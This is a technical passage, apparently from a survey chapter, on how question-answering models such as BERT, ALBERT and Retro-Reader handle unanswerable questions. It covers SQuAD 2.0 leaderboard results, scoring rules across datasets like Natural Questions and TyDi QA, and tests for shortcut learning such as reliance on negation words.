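Many programs apply the same rule with the sign reversed. They define the no-answer score as s_null minus the best span's score, and abstain when it exceeds a threshold δ. Here δ = −τ, so a τ of 2 becomes a δ of −2.

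### When the passage is too long

BERT can process at most 512 word pieces (whole words or fragments of rarer ones) at once, and the usual limit for SQuAD is 384. Most SQuAD paragraphs fit. BERT's program splits longer passages into overlapping windows that start 128 pieces apart, and the network processes the question again with each window.

A passage of 1,000 pieces with a question of 12 pieces makes six windows. If the answer is within the first 100 pieces, only the first window contains it, and the marker is the correct response for the other five in training. One answerable question therefore produces one example of answering and five of abstaining, which makes the model more inclined to abstain than the labels alone would.

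At test time, the system must combine the scores from all the windows into a single decision. A passage answers a question if any part of it does, so the system should abstain only if every window seems to lack an answer. The program therefore compares the lowest null score from any window with the highest span score from any window. If the first window has a null score of 1 and a span score of 6, and the other five have null scores of 7 and span scores of 2, the program compares 1 with 6 and answers.

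This rule can fail because the two scores may come from different windows:

| | Null score | Best span |
|---|---|---|
| Window A | 6 | 2 |
| Window B | 1 | 0 |

In both windows, the null answer is clearly more probable than the best span. But the system compares the lowest null score, 1, with the best span score, 2, so with τ at 0 it returns the span from window A. Clark and Gardner had found the same weakness when they compared spans from separate paragraphs, each with its own softmax. A positive τ prevents some of these errors, and a τ of at least 1 prevents this one.

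### The leaderboard from 2018 to 2021

Without a separate verifier, BERT scored 83.1 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 5.1 points more than the best system that did not use BERT. Its development-set F1 was 9.0 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, less than half the 19.5-point drop for DocQA with ELMo on the test sets.

Other pretrained networks soon did better. In their survey *Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2020) attribute much of the field's rapid progress to such models and compare how they were trained. XLNet was trained to predict words in shuffled orders. RoBERTa was still trained to predict hidden words, as BERT was, but no longer to judge whether two texts belonged together. ALBERT was trained to judge whether two pieces of text were in the right order instead of whether they belonged together, and ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network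 had replaced. The scores below are for single models on Stanford University's leaderboard.

| | Date | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | November 2018 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| XLNet | May 2019 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| ELECTRA | March 2020 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| People | | 86.8 | 89.5 |

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT without next-sentence prediction, so that training task was not essential for detecting missing answers. It might seem to be good preparation because it used the vector C of the [CLS] token, which BERT also uses to score "no answer." Better training also accounted for part of the progress. In July 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington submitted both the original BERT, which scored 83.3, and a tuned version, which scored 85.9.

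On 20 March 2019, an ensemble called BERT + DAE + AoA, from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK, became the first system to pass the human score. It scored 87.147 EM and 89.474 F1, against 86.831 and 89.452 for people. Its lead was equivalent to about 28 of the 8,862 test questions in EM and about two in F1. RoBERTa was the first single model with a higher F1 than people, but its EM was lower than theirs by the equivalent of one question. An anonymous single model, UPM, passed both human scores six days later.

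According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, systems took 10 months to reach the human F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 25 months on SQuAD 1.1. A system passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018, just before BERT appeared. Developers working on SQuAD 2.0 had BERT for the last four and a half months, when about half of the 23-point improvement came, so the shorter time does not mean that the new task was easier.

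Progress then slowed. The best F1 was 92.4 by November 2019 and rose by only 0.8 points over the next 19 months. The highest entry is IE-Net, an ensemble from Ricoh dated 4 June 2021, with 90.9 EM and 93.2 F1. No later entry beat it, and the last ones are from September 2023.

### Retro-Reader

Many of the leading entries combined a pretrained network with a verifier. Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2021), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe one that took first place in January 2020. They compare their system, Retro-Reader, to a person who skims a text and then rereads it to check an answer. In practice, two full-sized networks read the same text in parallel:

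1. The first network only classifies the question. It computes one score for "unanswerable" and another for "answerable", and subtracts the second from the first to get an external score.
2. The second network finds the best span and the null score, as BERT does, and subtracts the span's score from the null score. In training, it also has an internal classifier for answerability, which counts for half of its loss.
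3. The system combines the results as v = 0.5 × (s_null − s_span) + 0.5 × external score.
4. It abstains if *v* exceeds a threshold δ, tuned on the development set.

In the treaty example, s_null − s_span is 6.0 − 7.5, or −1.5. If δ is −1, the second network alone would return the wrong span. With an external score of 2.5 from the first network, *v* is 0.5 and the system abstains.

The paper's text reverses the rule, so that the system answers when the score is above the threshold. Its worked example shows the intended direction. The passage describes Southern California as the third most populated megalopolis in the United States, and the question is which are the second and third most populated after Southern California. The null score is 1.73, the span score is 0.03 and the threshold δ is −0.98. The difference of 1.70 is well above the threshold, so the system correctly abstains.

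The printed formula for *v* also omits the internal classifier's output. If the program follows the formula, that classifier affects the result only by changing what the second network learns. Similarly, adding a classifier to the SAN reader in 2018 improved it even when the system ignored the classifier's prediction.

On the test set, Retro-Reader raised F1 from 90.9 to 91.4 with ALBERT and from 91.4 to 92.1 with ELECTRA. Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from Hu and colleagues' work on verifiers, by testing whether a second ordinary reader would help as much:

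| Development set | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Two ALBERT readers | 87.6 | 90.6 |
| Retro-Reader on ALBERT | 87.8 | 90.9 |

More than half of the improvement came from simply having a second network. The remaining 0.2-point advantage in EM is about 24 questions out of 11,873. Checking answerability separately may still have been the better use of a second network, but the benefit was small.

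Zhang and colleagues also tried adding two versions of a layer that explicitly compared the question with the passage, a kind of component that systems such as BiDAF had relied on. One version raised ALBERT's F1 by 0.1 and the other lowered it by 0.2, apparently because the pretrained network already made the comparison well enough.

### Which questions supplied the gains

The leaderboard gives only overall scores, but Zhang and colleagues report separate HasAns and NoAns scores for BERT and ALBERT on the development set. The table also includes two systems from 2018.

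| | HasAns F1 | NoAns |
|---|---|---|
| DocQA with ELMo | about 64 | 71.0 |
| Hu and colleagues' reader and verifier | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| BERT | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| Retro-Reader on BERT | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| ALBERT | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| Retro-Reader on ALBERT | 89.4 | 92.4 |

The BERT figures are close to those in *BERT-large finetuned on squad v2*. From BERT to ALBERT, HasAns rose by 8.7 points and NoAns by 8.4, so answerable and unanswerable questions contributed almost equally to the improvement. BERT's improvement over Hu and colleagues' system was less even, with gains of 10.2 points on HasAns and 3.6 on NoAns.

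HasAns falls when a system withholds a correct answer as well as when it chooses a wrong one, so the rise in HasAns does not mean that half of the progress was in finding answers. SQuAD 1.1 helps to separate the two effects because systems never abstain on it. BERT's development F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was 90.9, about 10 points above its HasAns score, so withheld answers probably account for most of that gap. No system on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard has scored above 95.7. Even if ALBERT chose spans that well, better spans would explain only about 5 points of its 8.7-point gain on HasAns, and the rest would have to come from withholding fewer correct answers.

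Half of the questions are answerable, so those 5 points account for at most about 2.5 points of overall F1. ALBERT led BERT by 8.5 points overall, so roughly 6 of those points came from better decisions about when to answer. This estimate is rough because the two versions of SQuAD have different questions and the models were trained on each version separately, but it suggests that pretraining improved the recognition of unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 more than it improved the choice of spans.

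Retro-Reader's classifiers had a smaller and less consistent effect. With BERT, they raised NoAns by 2.2 points and lowered HasAns by 0.7, while Hu and colleagues' verifier had mostly raised HasAns. Zhang and colleagues caution that the threshold search can raise one score by lowering the other, so these differences may partly reflect the thresholds chosen. With ALBERT, the classifiers raised both scores, which a change of threshold alone could not have done.

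### What passing the human score meant

The human score came from a majority vote of crowdworkers, so single models had probably passed the average worker before they passed that score. Careful readers with more time might have done better than either.

Unlike the workers, the systems also trained on 130,319 labelled questions from the same source as the test. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system can give the expected response without clear evidence for it by using accidental patterns that the training and test data share and that people cannot find. One such pattern in SQuAD 2.0 is the frequent use of "never" in unanswerable questions.

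Training can also teach a system where crowdworkers tend to end an answer. This seems to have mattered on SQuAD 1.1, where XLNet beat the human score by 7.6 points in EM but only 3.9 in F1. It explains little of the lead on SQuAD 2.0, where IE-Net was ahead by 4.1 points in EM and 3.8 in F1. Most of IE-Net's advantage therefore came from questions where either the system or the human was right and the other was entirely wrong.

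Wrong labels make scores at this level hard to interpret. If 7% to 10.9% of the "unanswerable" questions do have an answer, as the two hand-checked samples suggest, a reader who judged every question correctly would have a NoAns score of only about 89 to 93. ALBERT's 91.4 and Retro-Reader's 92.4 are already in that range. A further rise in NoAns could mean that a system was better at recognizing missing answers, or equally that it had learned to abstain on answerable questions that resembled the unanswerable ones. Wrong labels would also lower a perfect reader's overall F1 by 3 to 5 points, so IE-Net was only 2 to 4 points below the score such a reader would get.

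Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that without a fair comparison, nobody can claim that people were still better. They recommend training annotators well, paying them well, and publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate the best and worst individual scores as well as the score of the vote.

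## Other datasets with unanswerable questions (2017–2022)

People wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions after reading the paragraph, deliberately asking things it did not answer. French and Vietnamese datasets used the same method. In five other datasets, people asked questions before seeing the text, and some of those questions had no answer in it. The two methods produce different kinds of unanswerable question, and the datasets also differ in how much a system gains by abstaining.

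### The SQuAD 2.0 pattern in French and Vietnamese

In *FQuAD2.0*, Heinrich, Viaud and Belblidia (2022) hired 18 students to write 17,765 unanswerable questions in French about paragraphs from an older dataset, FQuAD 1.1. The guidelines required students to think of an answerable question and then make it unanswerable by swapping a name, adding a negation or making some other change. SQuAD 2.0's tutorial had shown workers this method but had not required it. Each student worked on only one of the training, development and test sets, so a system could not score higher on the test set by learning a particular writer's habits in training.

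Heinrich and colleagues report HasAns F1 as in SQuAD 2.0, but they replace the NoAns score with NoAnsF1. This combines precision, the share of the system's abstentions that were correct, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Recall is the same as SQuAD 2.0's NoAns score. Their best system, the French pretrained model CamemBERT-large, had a precision of 93.6 and a recall of 73.4, which gives a NoAnsF1 of 82.3. Comparing that NoAnsF1 with a NoAns score from SQuAD 2.0 would overrate the French system by about 9 points.

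The model abstained too rarely, probably because unanswerable questions made up 19% of its training data but 42% of the development set. The odds that a question was unanswerable were therefore three times as high in development as in training. Heinrich and colleagues do not report tuning a threshold to correct for this.

Learning to abstain lowered the large model's F1 on answerable questions only slightly, from 91.8 to 90.1, but lowered a smaller version's from 88.1 to 82.5. The large model also needed fewer examples. With 5,000 unanswerable training questions, it reached 88% of its best NoAnsF1, while the smaller model reached 66% of its best.

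Heinrich and colleagues compared the two languages by cutting each training set to 50,000 answerable and 10,000 unanswerable questions. An English model scored 73.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, and a French model of similar size scored 66.1 on FQuAD 2.0. They conclude that the French questions are harder, but a weaker French model would produce the same gap, and FQuAD 2.0 has no human score that could show which explanation is right.

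In *VLSP 2021* (2022), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues describe adding unanswerable questions to a Vietnamese dataset. The expanded dataset, UIT-ViQuAD 2.0, was used in a competition that attracted 77 teams and gave each of them 28,457 training questions. *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions* (2023) found the unanswerable questions in UIT-ViQuAD 2.0's development set still too easy and called for more questions written to mislead systems.

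### Asking without seeing the text

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in NewsQA (2017) after seeing only summaries of the news articles, so the articles don't answer some of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted 9.5% of the questions as unanswerable, while the share was about 14% in the test set that Kundu and Ng used. Kundu and Ng averaged F1 over all questions, so a correct abstention earned a full point, as in SQuAD 2.0.

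QuAC (2018) consists of conversations. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a "student" who has some background on a topic and asks questions, and a "teacher" who answers with spans from a Wikipedia text that the student cannot see. Many questions, such as "Was he close with anyone else?", depend on earlier ones. A system abstains by selecting a dummy word at the end of the text. Its F1 on an unanswerable question is 1 if it abstains and 0 otherwise.

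QuAC also has two measures that compare systems with people. HEQ-Q is the percentage of questions on which the system does at least as well as a human. HEQ-D is the percentage of conversations in which it does so on every question, so one false answer or needless abstention is enough to fail a conversation. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the pretrained model RoBERTa had an F1 of 66.5 and an HEQ-Q of 62.4, but an HEQ-D of only 7.2.

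Yatskar read the unanswerable questions for 50 texts from each of SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and CoQA, another dataset of conversations. The SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC questions divided as follows:

| | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable share of all questions | 50.1% | 20.2% |
| *Of the unanswerable questions:* | | |
| Nonsensical mixture of names and terms | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| Premise that contradicts the text | 21.3% | 0% |
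| About something the text only mentions in passing | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Information the text could have included | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Opposite of something in the text | 16.1% | 0% |
| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

None of the 73 QuAC questions contradicted the text it was about. A SQuAD 2.0 worker who has read that a correlation is "strictly negative" can ask when it is positive, but QuAC's questioners had not read the text and would contradict it only by accident. In Yatskar's view, SQuAD 2.0 mostly simulates a confused questioner, while QuAC simulates one who lacks information.

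CoQA's questioners could also see the text, and its 50 texts had only five unanswerable questions, two of which were mislabelled. People who can see a text apparently rarely ask about what it leaves out unless someone tells them to.

### How Natural Questions scores a missing answer

Natural Questions (2019) is a collection of real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page. The pages average 131 paragraphs, whereas SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with one paragraph. An annotator looks for a paragraph that answers the question, called the long answer, and then for a short answer within it. If no single paragraph answers the question, the annotator marks it "null" (no answer). In the training set, 50.1% of questions are null.

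Each development and test question has five annotators, who often disagree. The scoring program combines their labels and applies a threshold as follows:

1. If at least two of the five marked a long answer, the question counts as answerable. Otherwise, it counts as null. The same rule applies separately to short answers.
2. The system supplies its best answer to each question and a score for its confidence in that answer.
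3. The program keeps only answers whose scores reach a threshold. An answer is correct if the question counts as answerable and the answer exactly matches that of one of the annotators.
4. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 from these answers, as Levy and colleagues did.
5. The program tries the possible thresholds and reports the one with the highest F1, choosing separately for long and short answers.

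Under the first step, a question can count as answerable even if three of its five annotators found no answer. This makes sense for long pages, where an answer is easy to miss. If each annotator independently overlooked an existing answer 30% of the time, an answerable question would wrongly count as unanswerable about 3% of the time under this rule, compared with 16% if a majority had to find the answer. The rule also appears to raise the share of answerable questions, which is 58.9% in the development set and 49.9% in the training set, where each question has only one annotator.

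A correct abstention earns nothing directly under these rules. The next table shows the scores for six invented questions as a system answers more of them, starting with the one it is most confident about. Every answer it gives to an answerable question is correct.

| Question added | Precision | Recall | Natural Questions F1 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Answerable | 100 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
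| Answerable | 100 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Unanswerable | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Answerable | 75.0 | 100 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| Unanswerable | 60.0 | 100 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Unanswerable | 50.0 | 100 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

A system that always abstains scores 50 under SQuAD 2.0's rules and 0 under those of Natural Questions. Giving two answers scores the same as giving four under SQuAD 2.0's rules, but lower under those of Natural Questions.

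The two rules reward different kinds of caution. If a system returns *R* answers, *C* of them correct, and *G* questions are answerable, then

F1 = 2*C* / (*R* + *G*).

Returning one more answer adds 1 to *R* and, on average, *p* to *C*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This raises F1 if *p* is greater than *C* / (*R* + *G*), which is half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.57 should therefore return any answer that has more than about a 29% chance of being correct, regardless of why it might be wrong.

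On SQuAD 2.0, the chance that no answer exists matters because a wrong span on an answerable question scores no worse than abstaining. Suppose an answer has a 35% chance of being correct and there is a 40% chance that no answer exists. The system should return the answer on Natural Questions and abstain on SQuAD 2.0. If the chances are 20% and 10%, it should abstain on Natural Questions and return the answer on SQuAD 2.0.

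TyDi QA (2020) has a similar task in 11 languages, with questions written by native speakers who wanted to know the answer. In its training set, 59.9% of the questions have no answer. Its scoring also uses precision, recall and F1 on answers, so always abstaining scores 0 too. Short answers earn credit for partial overlap, measured in bytes instead of words. The final score is an average over languages.

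### Training on SQuAD 2.0 first

Training on SQuAD 2.0 still helped models answer questions from real searches. Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering*, trained a version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and then on Natural Questions. The first step raised short-answer F1 from 55.4 to 57.0 and long-answer F1 from 66.0 to 67.3. Pan and colleagues found SQuAD 1.1 less useful, probably because it has no unanswerable questions. Yatskar had found a similar gain of 2 points from training on SQuAD 2.0 before QuAC.

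The order of training seems to have mattered. When Pan and colleagues instead mixed 100,000 questions from older datasets into the Natural Questions training data, short-answer F1 fell to 54.7. But they found that slight changes in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, could move F1 by a couple of points. The 1.6-point gain is no larger than that, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established.

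Long pages also made it harder to learn when to abstain. Most of BERT's overlapping windows contain no answer, so Pan and colleagues trained on only a small sample of the empty ones. Their early models were too confident on unanswerable questions. Short-answer F1 rose from 46.2, when they kept 2% of the empty windows from both answerable and unanswerable questions, to 47.0, when they kept 1% from answerable questions and 4% from unanswerable ones.

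### What knowing the answer type was worth

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, measured how much misjudging answerability lowered systems' performance. They gave each system the type of answer each question had (short, long only or none) and had it respond accordingly. They tested ETC (a pretrained network for long texts) and a multilingual version of BERT.

| F1 | System alone | Told the answer type | Single annotator |
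|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, long answer (ETC) | 75.8 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Natural Questions, short answer (ETC) | 57.4 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| TyDi QA, long answer (BERT) | 65.2 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| TyDi QA, short answer (BERT) | 54.3 | 60.8 | 70.1 |

Some improvement was inevitable, since the systems could no longer answer an unanswerable question. On long answers, ETC came within 3 points of the 87.2 that a combined group of 25 annotators scored, so it could usually find the right paragraph when there was one. On short answers, its recall rose from 49.9 to 62.5, so at its chosen threshold it had been withholding about a fifth of the correct short answers it could find. Some of its errors came from selecting the wrong paragraph, a source of error that SQuAD 2.0 does not have. Telling ETC which paragraph held the answer helped almost as much as telling it the answer type, and with both, its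 short-answer F1 was 68.3.

Asai and Choi then compared how often systems judged answerability correctly:

| Accuracy | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT given only the question | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Full system | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 78.9% | 86.9% | |

The full system for SQuAD 2.0 was Retro-Reader. SQuAD 2.0 was by far the easiest of the three datasets with the paragraph, but the hardest without it. Its difficulty without the paragraph suggests that its question writers did fairly well at making answerable and unanswerable questions look alike.

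Real search queries can reveal more about whether they are answerable, even without a passage. Asai and Choi sampled 50 queries that both ETC and the question-only model had judged correctly, and about a third were too vague or not valid questions. Others asked for lists, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which a single paragraph seldom provides.

ETC's lower accuracy on Natural Questions is probably due partly to cases where careful people would also disagree about whether the page answers the question. Two annotators agreed on this only 78.9% of the time.

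### Why 800 questions had no answer

Asai and Choi investigated why so many real questions had no answer. They had annotators examine 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA, all of which every original annotator had marked as null. Native speakers examined the TyDi QA questions, which were in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. The new annotators could search the whole web for an answer.

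The first three rows below are "retrieval misses", valid questions paired with a page where no single paragraph was enough to answer them. The TyDi QA column combines the five languages.

| Reason | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | ETC's error rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact missing from the page | 25% | 61% | 24.1% |
| Needs a longer explanation | 20% | 7% | 22.9% |
| Needs evidence from several places | 6% | 15% | 18.5% |
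| Invalid question | 38% | 8% | 7.2% |
| False premise | 3% | 2% | 14.3% |
| Invalid answer: the annotators missed it | 8% | 7% | 48.6% |

The largest group in TyDi QA often resulted from a poor search. One Japanese question asked how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. The search had returned a page about a voice actor who once played a character named Vincent. Japanese Wikipedia's article on Lombardi gives the answer, 57. About half of the missing facts in TyDi QA were on another Wikipedia page. Others were in tables or summary boxes that TyDi QA removes from the original page. For Natural Questions, about three quarters of the answers that the annotators found were outside Wikipedia.

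In Natural Questions, the largest group was invalid questions, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which names a record without asking anything about it. ETC seldom tried to answer these, but it made more errors when the page covered something similar to the subject of the question. For example, a system was asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about the song "My Life", and it confidently returned Billy Joel. This distractor came from an ordinary search, whereas SQuAD 2.0's writers created such distractors on purpose.

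Questions with false premises were rare, although they made up a fifth of Yatskar's SQuAD 2.0 sample. One such question is which Harry Potter film came out in 2008. None did, because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009.

ETC's 48.6% error rate on invalid answers is misleading because these questions did have an answer on the page. The system sometimes found that answer and was marked wrong. Unanimous null labels were therefore wrong roughly as often as the "unanswerable" labels in the two hand-checked samples from SQuAD 2.0.

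### Questions about privacy policies

In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) studied unanswerable questions about privacy policies, where the reason an answer is missing has practical consequences. Crowdworkers saw the store pages of 35 mobile apps, but not their privacy policies, and asked 1,750 questions about privacy. Seven people with legal training looked for answers in the policies, and legal experts then examined why 573 questions had none.

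They judged about 4% of these incomprehensible. A privacy policy could be expected to answer half of the rest. Another 33% concerned privacy but were outside the scope of a policy, such as whether the messaging app Viber had ever had a privacy breach. The remaining 17% were about something else, such as how much storage space an app needed. Among the questions within the scope of a policy, 32% were too vague or ambiguous. Nearly all the others were reasonable questions that other companies' policies usually answer.

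Multiplying these shares gives about 180 questions, or 31% of the 573, that were clear and suitable but that the policy did not address. A user may learn something from the company's omission in these cases. A vague question instead needs clarification, and a question about past breaches needs another source. Ravichander and colleagues argue that systems should treat these cases differently.

They also read 100 null questions from Natural Questions. For 42, the page lacked the answer, and 20 were not questions. Only two had false premises, close to Asai and Choi's 3%. Davis suggests that the best response to a question with a false premise is to deny the premise, which a system cannot do by returning an empty string.

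### One label with several meanings

The datasets use similar labels for different situations. UIT-ViQuAD 2.0 shares SQuAD 2.0's basic definition, that the supplied text does not state the answer. The others compare as follows:

| Dataset | What "unanswerable" means | F1 for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The paragraph does not answer a question that someone wrote to look answerable | 48.9 (test) |
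| FQuAD 2.0 | The same, for an altered version of an answerable question | 42.4 (development) |
| NewsQA | The article lacks something that its summary led a reader to ask about | About 14 |
| QuAC | The teacher found no answer in a text hidden from the student | About 20 |
| Natural Questions | Fewer than two of five annotators found one paragraph that was enough | 0 |
| TyDi QA | No single paragraph is enough, with tables and summary boxes removed | 0 |
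| Privacy policies | Legal experts found no evidence in the policy | 28.0 |

The last column shows one reason not to compare overall scores directly. ETC's short-answer F1 of 57.4 on Natural Questions is 57.4 points above the score for always abstaining, while the same F1 on SQuAD 2.0 would be less than 9 points above that dataset's score for always abstaining. The Natural Questions figure also uses a threshold that the program selected using the correct labels, whereas a SQuAD 2.0 test score uses a threshold fixed beforehand.

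Separate scores for unanswerable questions would remove the first problem, but they would still mean different things on the two datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, a system gets credit for rejecting a plausible answer that the paragraph does not support. On Natural Questions, giving no answer can be correct because the search query was not a question, Google returned the wrong page, or the answer was spread over two paragraphs. Only some of these cases require the system to compare the question closely with the text.

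## What the models had learned: tests for shortcuts and transfer (2020–2023)

By 2020, ALBERT abstained on 91.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. It may have compared each question with the paragraph and detected that the information was missing, or it may have learned the question writers' habits, such as their frequent use of "never" in unanswerable questions. Since either would produce a high NoAns score, researchers removed parts of the input, altered questions and paragraphs, and tested models on questions from other sources to tell the two apart.

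### The question without the paragraph

A model that sees only the question cannot check whether the paragraph answers it, so any accuracy above chance must come from how the question is written. Asai and Choi's question-only version of BERT judged answerability correctly for 63.0% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, against 50% by chance. A system would get the same result by judging 26% of the questions correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

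Negation words probably account for much of this. In the development set, 16.3% of the unanswerable questions that Lee and colleagues labelled were negations. A rule that abstained on those questions and answered all others would be right about 58% of the time, which would account for 8 of the 13 points above chance. The real gain would be slightly smaller, since some answerable questions also contain negation words.

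The 63.0% may underestimate how well a question's wording predicts whether it is answerable. Only a third of the training questions are unanswerable, so a classifier trained on them will tend to choose "answerable" too often on the development set. Still, Retro-Reader reached 94.1% with the paragraph, so most of its accuracy depended on the paragraph. It could have used the paragraph shallowly, for instance by checking which of the question's words appeared there.

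### Removing part of the input

For *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari trained BERT-Base on five datasets separately and then tested each model on damaged versions of the development questions. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored as follows:

| Input | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6 |
| Paragraph's sentences in random order | 70.5 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 |
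| First word of the question | 22.8 |
| No question | 49.5 |

In the last row, the model's score without a question is 65% of its score with one, evidently because it abstained almost every time. Abstaining is a sensible response to a missing question, and a system that never answers scores 50.1 on this set because it gets credit on half of the questions. Sen and Saffari also cite unanswerable questions as the reason for the rise from 22.8, but they still list the result as evidence that models can return correct answers without a question, which the SQuAD 2.0 score does not show.

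The score of 22.8 is more revealing because the single word "Who" was often enough to make the model return a span, though it is no more answerable than an empty question. Even if the model scored nothing on the answerable questions, it abstained on at most 46% of the unanswerable ones (22.8 / 50.1). Training had included no one-word questions, however, so this is only weak evidence of how the model handled complete ones.

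Shuffling the sentences lowered the model's score by only 5.1 points. Sen and Saffari conclude that many questions do not require an understanding of the paragraph's structure. People probably do not need that understanding for many questions either, because one sentence usually contains the evidence. The model could have scored 70.5 on the shuffled paragraphs while still comparing the question carefully with that sentence.

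In another test, they replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same paragraphs. F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 32.1, and they consider 32.1 suspiciously high. But about 8,700 correct examples remained, and the random strings had no consistent pattern, so a pretrained model may have learned from the correct ones.

The simplest baseline, which returns the first person named in the paragraph whatever the question, scored 26.7. This score is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is far below the score of a system that never answers, and if the baseline returned nothing for paragraphs that named nobody, many of its points came from abstaining.

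### Negation

Sen and Saffari also tested whether the model treated a negation word as a sign that there was no answer. A program negated every development question, either by changing a common verb ("is" to "isn't") or by inserting "never" before the main verb. For example, "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They kept the original answers as references, so a low score is good because it means the model stopped giving the old answer when the question's meaning changed.

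| Training and test data | Original F1 | F1 after negation | Unanswerable share of training questions with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 | 34% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 | 17% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 | 6% |

The 2.0 presumably covers only the answerable questions, because a model that abstained on everything would otherwise have scored 50.1.

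The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never gave the original answer to a negated question, while the other models often did. This could reflect better understanding, but a model that had learned to abstain whenever a question contained "n't" or "never" would get the same score. Sen and Saffari favour the second explanation, because only SQuAD 2.0's training data had such a strong link between negation and missing answers.

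Their test could not show whether models understood negative questions or relied on the negation word, because it had no negative questions that the paragraph answered. If a paragraph says that every colony except Georgia sent delegates, a model that understands the question "Which colony didn't send delegates?" would return "Georgia", while one that relies on the negation word would abstain.

Tran, Do and colleagues later left the questions unchanged and added a negated sentence to each paragraph (*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, 2023). They made the sentence by turning the question into a statement with a false answer and inserting "not" before the first adjective. For example, one question asks which choice is typically left independent, and the paragraph gives the answer, "encoding". They added "base64 choice is typically left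 not independent". The correct answer does not change, because the original evidence is still there.

They tried this on BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a BERT variant pretrained to predict whole spans), all trained on SQuAD 2.0. The models' F1 on answerable questions fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the models abstained after first answering correctly. On another 18% to 23%, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

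Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge answerability mainly from it. The large number of new abstentions fits this explanation. However, of 100 added sentences they checked, only 43 were both fluent and meaningful, and 49 were meaningful but unnatural. They also did not run this test on models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from training on unanswerable questions.

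### What negation words cannot explain

Lee and colleagues used their SQuAD2-CR labels to test whether models had learned little more than to abstain on negative questions. Such models would have failed on the other kinds of unanswerable questions. The table gives the share of questions in each group on which each of three systems abstained.

| Cause | Share of labelled questions | DocQA with ELMo | BERT-Large | ALBERT |
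|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 16.3% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Number swap | 8.2% | 59.4% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Antonym | 19.1% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Mutual exclusion | 8.2% | 62.9% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Entity swap | 36.1% | 58.5% | 72.5% | 88.2% |
| No information | 12.1% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 83.2% |

With the negations excluded, DocQA abstained on about 61% of the remaining questions, BERT on 78% and ALBERT on 90%. ALBERT's HasAns F1 was 89.0, so it was not simply abstaining on everything. The entity swaps are especially good evidence that it used the paragraph, because often every word in such a question appears in the text. To abstain on 88% of these questions and still answer most of the answerable ones, ALBERT must have been sensitive to how the words were related.

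It did worst on the "no information" group, which comes closest to plain missing information. For example, one paragraph lists the state flower and other symbols of Victoria, and the question asks for the state colour. Because this group is small, the NoAns score mostly measures how well a system detects altered questions.

Lee and colleagues also marked the words that made each question unanswerable, such as "not common" in "What is one not common example of a critical complexity measure?" They compared these labels with two systems' attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each word. ALBERT's later layers tended to give high weight to the marked words. Hu and colleagues' verifier sometimes made the right decision while giving most weight to other words. But the published comparison shows only three questions, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights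 explain a model's output.

### Searching for questions that mislead

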